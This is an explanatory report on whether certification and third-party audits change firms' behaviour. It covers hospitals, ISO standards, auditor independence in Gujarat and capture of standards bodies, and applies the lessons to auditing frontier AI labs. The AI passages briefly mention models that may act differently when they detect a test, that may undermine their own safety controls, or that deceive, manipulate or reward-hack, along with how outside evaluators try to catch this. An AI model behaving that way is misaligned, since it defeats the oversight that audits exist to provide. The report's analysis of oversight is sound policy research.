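A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only three of the 287 sites it had certified in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, but the sample is too small to be sure that they were better than average. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and eventually stopped accepting new applicants. c:cure, the strict British security certificate, had also attracted few firms.

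### Inspected hospitals

Hospitals offer much better data because they treat millions of patients and record who dies. An American hospital that wants payments from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, needs either accreditation from an approved private organisation or an inspection by a state agency. The largest of these organisations is the Joint Commission.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared accredited hospitals with those that chose state inspection, using 4.2 million admissions to 4,400 hospitals. It adjusted for patients' illnesses and for differences between hospitals, since the state-inspected ones were more often small and rural.

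| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' ratings, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Accredited hospitals had significantly fewer medical readmissions, but patients gave slightly higher ratings to state-inspected hospitals.

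Every hospital in Lam and colleagues' study was inspected by either a private accreditor or the state. The results are good evidence that private accreditors did about as well as state inspectors, and PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, a summary from an American health agency, suggests that the two kinds of inspection may have converged. But without uninspected hospitals for comparison, the study provides little evidence of what either kind achieved, or of whether accreditation was worth the money, as some in the press and Congress were already asking.

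The choice of private accreditor does not seem to matter much either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, published in 2026, compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a newer competitor, DNV. Only one of 24 outcomes differed significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

Supporters of accreditation point to the wider literature. Pellegrini (2019), replying to Lam and colleagues in a column for the American College of Surgeons, reported that 135 of 170 statistical studies favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and no study found overall harm.

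Counts like these give a weak study as much weight as a strong one. Several of the favourable studies in the review compared hospitals that met many of the accreditor's standards with hospitals that met fewer. A well-run hospital is likely both to pass inspections and to save more patients, so good management could explain the difference. Other studies measured things that accreditors check directly. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) found that accredited hospitals were better at giving patients recommended care. Four of the five researchers worked for the Joint Commission.

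The most convincing evidence that inspections change behaviour comes from unannounced hospital inspections. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, arrives without warning, so patients admitted that week should be much like those admitted a week earlier or later. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared inspection weeks with the three weeks before and the three weeks after at 1,984 hospitals. Among patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 800 admissions. The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, and it disappeared after the inspectors left.

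The staff evidently knew how to give slightly safer care, and did so when someone was watching. An accreditor that visits every 18 to 36 months watches them for very few weeks.

### Management certificates with an outside audit

ISO 14001, the environmental standard, requires a company to assign responsibility for environmental problems and have a plan for correcting them. An outside auditor returns every year to renew the certificate. But the standard sets no limit on pollution, and a plant does not have to show that it obeys the law more often than before.

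In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) tested whether certified plants spent less time in breach of American clean air rules. They studied 3,709 plants, 151 of which were certified. In 2000 and 2001, the certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of four days a year. After using a model to correct for which plants chose to get certified, they estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

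The two results fit together only if, without certification, the certified plants would have been about six points worse than the rest. The plants' earlier records give this some support. Those that had been out of compliance about half the time in 1995 and 1996 were nearly twice as likely to get certified as those that had always or never complied. The correction relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect whether it seeks a certificate but don't otherwise affect whether it breaks the rules. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that the rules mostly dictate equipment and procedures, not amounts of pollution. But a plant with heavy emissions may also have more equipment that can fail.

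Certified plants also did better in each of several other statistical models. This is fairly good evidence that certification helped, but much weaker evidence that the size of the effect was 25 days.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, the adopters' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

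Companies already preparing to expand may have sought certificates to win new customers, and matching cannot rule that out. The small change in injuries is unsurprising, because ISO 9001 is meant to give customers consistent products, with worker safety at most a by-product.

A study of forest certification was less encouraging. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private body founded in 1993, sets rules for responsible logging, and independent auditors inspect certified forests every year. In *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter (2018) compared certified forests in Mexico with matched uncertified ones, before and after certification, and could not detect any effect on deforestation.

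A lack of outside auditing can't explain that result. One possible explanation is that people clear tropical forest largely for farming, which a logging standard does little to prevent. Another is that the forest owners who seek certificates never intended to clear their land.

### Paperwork and practice

A certified company can have all the required documents and still work as it did before. Sociologists call this decoupling. A factory might write a procedure for handling toxic waste, train its staff the month before the audit, and then let them go back to old habits. Merchants that let a security control lapse between payment card assessments are a mild example.

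Average effects are hard to interpret because some firms get certified without fully implementing the standard. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities varied widely in how well they implemented ISO 14001, and that those that implemented it well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it badly. A small average effect may therefore combine a real improvement at some plants with almost none at others, even though all of them hold the same certificate.

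Customers can reduce the problem by checking how certified firms actually behave. Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms in China and found that they followed the standard more closely when their customers monitored them and were likely to punish lapses. A buyer who only asks for a copy of the certificate puts much less pressure on the firm.

King and Lenox also warn that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" for the worst performers. Without one, each firm would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Those differences disappear when every firm adopts the same standard on paper.

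A frontier lab could quite easily follow a standard on paper without changing its behavior. For example, it might hold a risk meeting before every release and keep excellent minutes, but never delay a model. An auditor is more likely to notice this from records of everyday work, such as the timestamps on OpenAI's monitoring alerts, than from documents that staff write for the audit.

### What separates the stronger programmes

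King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. These programmes also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a way to change their rules. INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, fits this description. According to King and Lenox, it twice gave its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

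The results fit this account only in part:

| Programme | Outside check in the period studied | Consequence of falling short | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None required | Expulsion, never used | No reduction in pollution, but fewer serious accidents |
| TRUSTe | Limited | Loss of the seal, very rare | Certified sites less trustworthy than others |
| Hospital accreditation | Unannounced visits | Possible loss of Medicare payments | About the same as state inspection, with fewer deaths during visits |
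| ISO 14001 | Annual audit | Possible loss of the certificate | Better compliance with clean air rules |
| ISO 9001 | Regular audits | Possible loss of the certificate | Better survival and growth, little change in injuries |
| Forest certification in Mexico | Annual audit | Possible loss of the certificate | No detectable effect on deforestation |

The two programmes with the least outside checking, Responsible Care and TRUSTe, produced the worst results. But annual audits of Mexican forests had no measurable effect on deforestation, and chemical companies reduced accidents while assessing themselves. An outside audit probably helps, but nothing in the table suggests that it is necessary or sufficient. Audit quality matters too, and experiments in India have shown that it depends on who pays the auditor.

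Government regulation may explain part of ISO 14001's success. Government inspectors could visit and fine certified plants, and plants that had been inspected more often were more likely to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work if the law behind it were weaker.

The results also depend on how closely the outcome is related to what the standard requires and what the firm wants. ISO 14001 makes managers look for environmental problems, so they plausibly find legal breaches sooner. Hospital accreditors check procedures, and the benefits seem clearer for procedures than for deaths. Pellegrini defends accreditation on similar grounds, arguing that researchers should measure the outcomes it is designed to improve. That is fair to the accreditor, but patients want to know whether accreditation makes them more likely to survive.

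Studies of a single programme can also reach opposite conclusions. Under an American government programme called 33/50, companies volunteered to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. One study found that the programme had worked, and later ones found that it had not. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the debate over voluntary pollution programmes as divided between studies that find them quite effective and studies that find them useless or even harmful. One favourable study of AI certification would therefore be weak evidence that it works.

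### Few labs and rare disasters

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, was only published in 2023, so its certificates have had little time to affect how companies behave. Even with more time, it may be hard to tell whether certification helps prevent the outcome that matters most, a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. Such a catastrophe would be much rarer than chemical accidents, which King and Lenox left out of their measure because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance.

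Suppose, purely for illustration, that an uncertified lab has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year and that certification halves it. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two yearly chances, a common approximation for the number of lab-years researchers need in each group is

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figure 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With annual chances of 1% and 0.5%, *n* is about 4,700 lab-years in each group, so ten certified labs and ten uncertified ones would need to operate for 470 years.

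Researchers may have no uncertified labs to compare with certified ones. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join a self-regulation programme at the same time, which makes the programme's effect hard to identify. That happened with INPO, and it could happen with the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Illinois will require audits of all large frontier developers from 2028. Researchers could compare the years before and after, but the models will also have changed a great deal.

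Researchers could study smaller and more frequent events instead, such as security breaches, monitoring failures and agents that exceed their instructions. Counting what the labs report would not be enough, because a certified lab may look harder for incidents and so report more. King and Lenox had the same worry about members of the chemical industry's program, who might have looked dirtier because they measured their emissions more carefully. Outside testers could avoid this problem by trying to break into each lab's systems and recording how often they succeed.

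A standards body could also make its own programme easier to evaluate. It could randomly choose which labs to audit first, or which weeks to visit them, and compare their conduct with and without an auditor present. The hospital study suggests that inspection visits can have a measurable effect, though it covered 1.7 million admissions. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test, as hospital staff may during an inspection week, so auditors would need to examine ordinary use as well as formal evaluations.

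Even good data on small incidents would be an uncertain guide to catastrophes. Responsible Care would have looked like a great success judged by its accident record but a failure judged by pollution. If labs respond as the chemical companies seem to have done, a standard will do most to prevent harms that also hurt the lab, such as the theft of a valuable model. It will do less about risks that fall mainly on other people, unless someone who can penalise the lab checks those too.

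## Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor

A company that needs a certificate usually chooses and pays its own auditor. Auditors may therefore lose clients if they report too many problems and attract more if they are known to be lenient. In 2009, four economists began a field experiment in India to test what happens when companies can't choose their auditors.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

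Since 1996, the industrial state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor, under rules that look strict on paper. Auditors must requalify every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their licence for a false report.

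In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that audit prices were too low for many auditors to have done the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. People in the business said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200).

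The researchers and the regulator moved a random half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

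Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants still under the old system. For soot and other airborne particles, the plants' own auditors had reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

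Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest audits probably had the most effect on the dirtiest plants because the regulator was more likely to act against them. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was just above it.

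The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Still, this is the best evidence available that how auditors are hired and paid affects what they report, and that their clients then behave differently.

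### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why lenient audits are a problem even when most firms are honest:

P(careful | pass) = P(pass | careful) × P(careful) / P(pass)

Suppose 60 out of 100 firms are careful, and careful firms pass their audits 95% of the time while careless ones pass 80% of the time. Then 57 careful firms and 32 careless ones pass, so the chance that a certified firm is careful is 57/89, or about 64%. A customer would have guessed 60% without the audit, so they learn very little from the certificate.

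If the auditor passes only 20% of the careless firms, 57 careful firms and 8 careless ones get certificates. The chance that a certified firm is careful then rises to 57/65, or about 88%. Passing more of the careful firms would help much less. Even if all 60 passed the lenient audit, the chance would be only 65%.

A similar calculation is possible with the Gujarat estimates, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty:

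| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84% | 67% |
| Chance that a reported pass was true | 66% | 92% |

The usual system in Gujarat was therefore about as informative as the lenient audit in the invented example.

### Factory audits and credit ratings

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers to check for unsafe buildings, unpaid overtime and child labour. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had visited the factory before, and when the audit team had less training or experience.

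Who paid for each audit was not random, so the suppliers that paid for their own may have run safer factories. But the result agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which does not have that weakness. The finding about repeat visits poses a problem for AI audits, because an evaluator needs months to learn how a lab works, and the lab will understandably prefer one who already knows.

Credit rating agencies, which bond sellers have paid since the 1970s, have the same conflict of interest. They gave their top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Charging investors instead is difficult because a rating soon reaches people who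 haven't paid for it.

### Ali Enterprises and the Bangladesh Accord

In August 2012, the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, against SA8000, a private standard for working conditions, including health and safety. On 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but barred windows and locked exits had trapped many of the victims.

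A non-profit organisation had written the standard, a related body had accredited RINA, and RINA had used a local company to inspect the factory. RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths. Whoever was at fault, accreditation did not stop a dangerous factory from getting a certificate.

Seven months later the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited clothing factories inside it, but their audits did not cover the building's structure. Within weeks, international brands and two global trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 companies eventually joined. The brands funded it in proportion to how much they bought from the country. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives ran the inspections, so the factory owners neither chose nor paid the inspectors.

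Unlike most codes of conduct, the Bangladesh Accord was a binding contract. It published its inspection reports, and brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and they brought two cases in The Hague. In 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million, mostly to pay for repairs.

The inspectors covered more than 1,600 factories. By 2018, owners had fixed roughly 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, and scores of factories had lost the right to supply any member. A rival scheme run by North American companies, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, gave unions less power but reported fixing about 90% of the hazards. The results are therefore better evidence for independent inspectors and buyers willing to leave than for binding arbitration. Neither scheme had a proper comparison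 group, and the government and other buyers were also pressing for repairs.

The scope of inspections still mattered. In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Bangladesh Accord, and killed 13 people. The Accord's inspections had not covered boilers.

### How deep an AI audit can go

An AI audit that covers only a lab's best-known product could leave a similar gap. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an auditor can assess a public chatbot correctly and still misjudge the company, because an internal model may have wider permissions and weaker safeguards. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computers, its security and how its managers make decisions.

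They propose four levels of assurance, each with more access than the last:

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, with outside access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with deeper technical access, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
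| 3. High | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any concern | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might be able to say that it found no sign in three weeks that a model could reliably help with new cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the lab's own tests and confirm that staff had followed the rules before a release. Neither level would rule out that the lab had a second model it had not mentioned.

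Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible with existing technology. The main obstacles are that labs have to let outsiders see some of their most valuable secrets, and that few people have the skills to judge what they find. Cost matters less, since even several million dollars a year is tiny next to the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic.

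The proposal's rules on independence also become stricter as the level rises. Level 1 auditors would disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, people moving between labs and auditors would face waiting periods, and auditors would need income from more than one source. At level 3, someone other than the lab would have to pay the auditor, as in Gujarat. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they may benefit if labs accept the proposal, although they would also face stricter rules.

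### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its conclusions.

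OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will look for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. The areas it will examine include training, testing and internal use. Apollo is also allowed to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not do, which is useful because readers can't judge a clean report without knowing where the evaluator was allowed to look. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review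 of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) calls the four assessors credible and is glad that OpenAI started voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise. Even so, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see models in development could catch problems like the Hugging Face incident, which a test of the finished model would miss.

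Access does not make an evaluator independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

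Payment is a smaller concern with METR, which has historically relied on donations and declined payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But Anthropic chose METR and can decline to renew the arrangement. Under the new system in Gujarat, a plant could neither choose its auditor nor decline to renew the arrangement, and auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Nobody has a comparable duty to repeat METR's work.

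### What METR saw and what it could publish

Before METR had the new access, it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

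Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reviewer with access to the internal report could at least tell the public that the monitoring looked weaker, even without publishing the examples.

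METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. The assessment estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to say that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

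Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a lab speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR says much of that evidence could reasonably be read in several ways. A second team with the same access could check whether it reached the same conclusion. That would be the nearest equivalent to the re-checks in Gujarat, although it is harder for two teams to agree on what an ambiguous research log means than to measure the same waste water.

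METR also disagreed with Anthropic on one important point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The timing doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind, but the review shows that an evaluator chosen by a lab can publish an unwelcome finding, at least while the lab wants to be seen allowing it.

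### Who may audit under the White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep the promise with either a deep investigation or a narrow review by the firm that designed its controls.

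Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent quality checks. The article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules in his Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting those who do the work properly.

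Both firms would probably gain from rules that required accreditation, because they already know how to get it. A small research group like METR might find it harder. Rules that required long experience of testing frontier models would instead favour METR and Apollo over ordinary audit firms. These interests don't make the critics wrong about the gap. Desai herself says that a lab needs both kinds of assessor, since people who understand dangerous model behaviour may know little about checking internal controls, and vice versa.

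The labs have meanwhile begun to decide for themselves what counts as compliance. OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. Anthropic also mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it, but that standard can be hard to apply. Its own list of evaluators includes Accenture, a consultancy that agreed in December 2025 to help sell Claude to businesses. With revenue of nearly $70 billion a year, Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic, but a financial auditor with a similar sales partnership would have trouble passing as independent.

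### Checking the auditors

American accountants had to accept an outside inspector after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed too. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board the next year. The board, a private non-profit organisation supervised by the SEC, registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't cut off its funding.

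The board's staff found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. The figure overstates the problem, because inspectors seek out risky audits and a weak audit does not mean the accounts are wrong. But it suggests that even an old profession with detailed standards needs someone to check its work.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also copy much of the Gujarat system by collecting a fee from every large lab, assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them, and sending a second team to repeat a random sample of their tests.

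Random assignment of auditors would be harder with frontier labs than with textile plants, because there may be only a handful of qualified teams, and some will have worked for a competitor. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they would in AI. A three-year term that the lab could not end early would let an evaluator learn the systems without having to please the lab to keep the job.

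The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan could set up a system like this by contract, but the three labs would then choose the body that chooses their auditors. Illinois has a better opportunity because its law will require the labs to hire auditors from 2028. The state could still let each lab pick its own auditor, as Gujarat did in 1996.

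## Capture and the pull towards the weakest acceptable rule

Even an honest, independent auditor can only check a lab against the rules that exist, and those rules can be flawed in two ways. Some firms may shape them in their own favour, which is capture. Captured rules can still be very strict, as long as the strict parts fall on competitors. Drafters may also weaken the rules until every firm can accept them, and the result may be fair to every firm but do little for safety.

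### The boiler letter

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code requires heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. The US Supreme Court's decision in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how one manufacturer of these devices used the code against another.

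McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel, a newer company, sold a cut-off with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and decided to ask ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin worded the question to get a negative answer.

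Another vice president of the company signed the letter. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as they normally would, so he answered a question he had helped to write. He called his answer "unofficial", which meant he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee then signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery. In it, Hardin warned that a time delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. This did not follow, since a device mounted high enough could wait and still cut off the fuel in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen could now tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

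Hydrolevel complained in 1972. By then James was chairman of the subcommittee, which voted to confirm part of the original answer. ASME wrote back that the code did not prohibit time delays but added a warning James had suggested, and customers stayed away. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and decided that all its officials had acted properly. James's part in the letter came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything for salvage except the lawsuit.

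The Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law, even if it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. Customers believed the letter because it came from ASME, and the court reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to stop its officials misusing its name. If the society were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to look for misconduct. Three justices dissented, pointing out that ASME received at least 20,000 questions a year about this code, and that one fraudulent answer had led to an initial judgment of more than $7 million against a non-profit, while McDonnell & Miller had settled for $725,000.

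That seems harsh on ASME, but the lawsuit improved its procedures. ASME began publishing its interpretations of the code and, in doing so, found a few that needed correcting.

McDonnell & Miller achieved its aim through an interpretation of the standard, without having to change the text. An AI standards body will also have to interpret its rules, for example when a developer asks whether an unusual safeguard is adequate, and an official on loan from a rival lab could do a lot of damage with one answer.

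### The packed meeting

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. The code allowed builders to run wiring through steel pipes, known as conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed allowing plastic as well, and an NFPA expert panel agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting.

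The US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) recounts how Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people and paid more than $100,000 for their membership, registration and expenses, according to Case Briefs Co's *Allied Tube Conduit Corp v Indian Head Inc*. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed if five of the recruits had not voted.

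The association's board rejected an appeal because Allied had circumvented the rules without breaking them. A jury later accepted that Allied had believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe, but still found that it had subverted the process. The jury put Indian Head's losses at $3.8 million, which American competition law triples.

Allied argued that it had only been lobbying, since governments routinely adopted the code and American law lets companies jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that hurts their competitors. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that a private association, whose members may have commercial reasons to restrict competition, is not a legislature. Following the association's rules was no defence either, because a standard is only good for competition if safeguards exist against biased members.

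At the National Fire Protection Association's 2024 technical meeting, members' votes were only recommendations to a standards council, which decides based on the whole record (NFPA, 2024). That should make packing a meeting with supporters less worthwhile.

Courts are a slow remedy. The Supreme Court ruled on the boiler letter eleven years after it was sent, and on the NFPA vote eight years after it was held. A lab that lost a market because a standards body made a biased ruling on one of its models would have replaced that model many times before it won in court.

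### Who sits on the European AI committee

Influence is harder to spot when a company's employees join a committee over several years. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act. The two bodies don't publish a list of its members, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation.

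*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used LinkedIn and other public pages to identify 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 55% represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

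The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, the Commission cited a survey of the committee that suggested the opposite, with civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together making up more than half.

Both counts could be right. If the consultants described themselves as independent in the survey, companies would make up only 38% of the campaigners' sample. But neither count is very reliable. The campaigners missed anyone who does not advertise their membership. The Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts but did not say how many of them had answered the survey, and outsiders can't open the platform that holds the detailed results.

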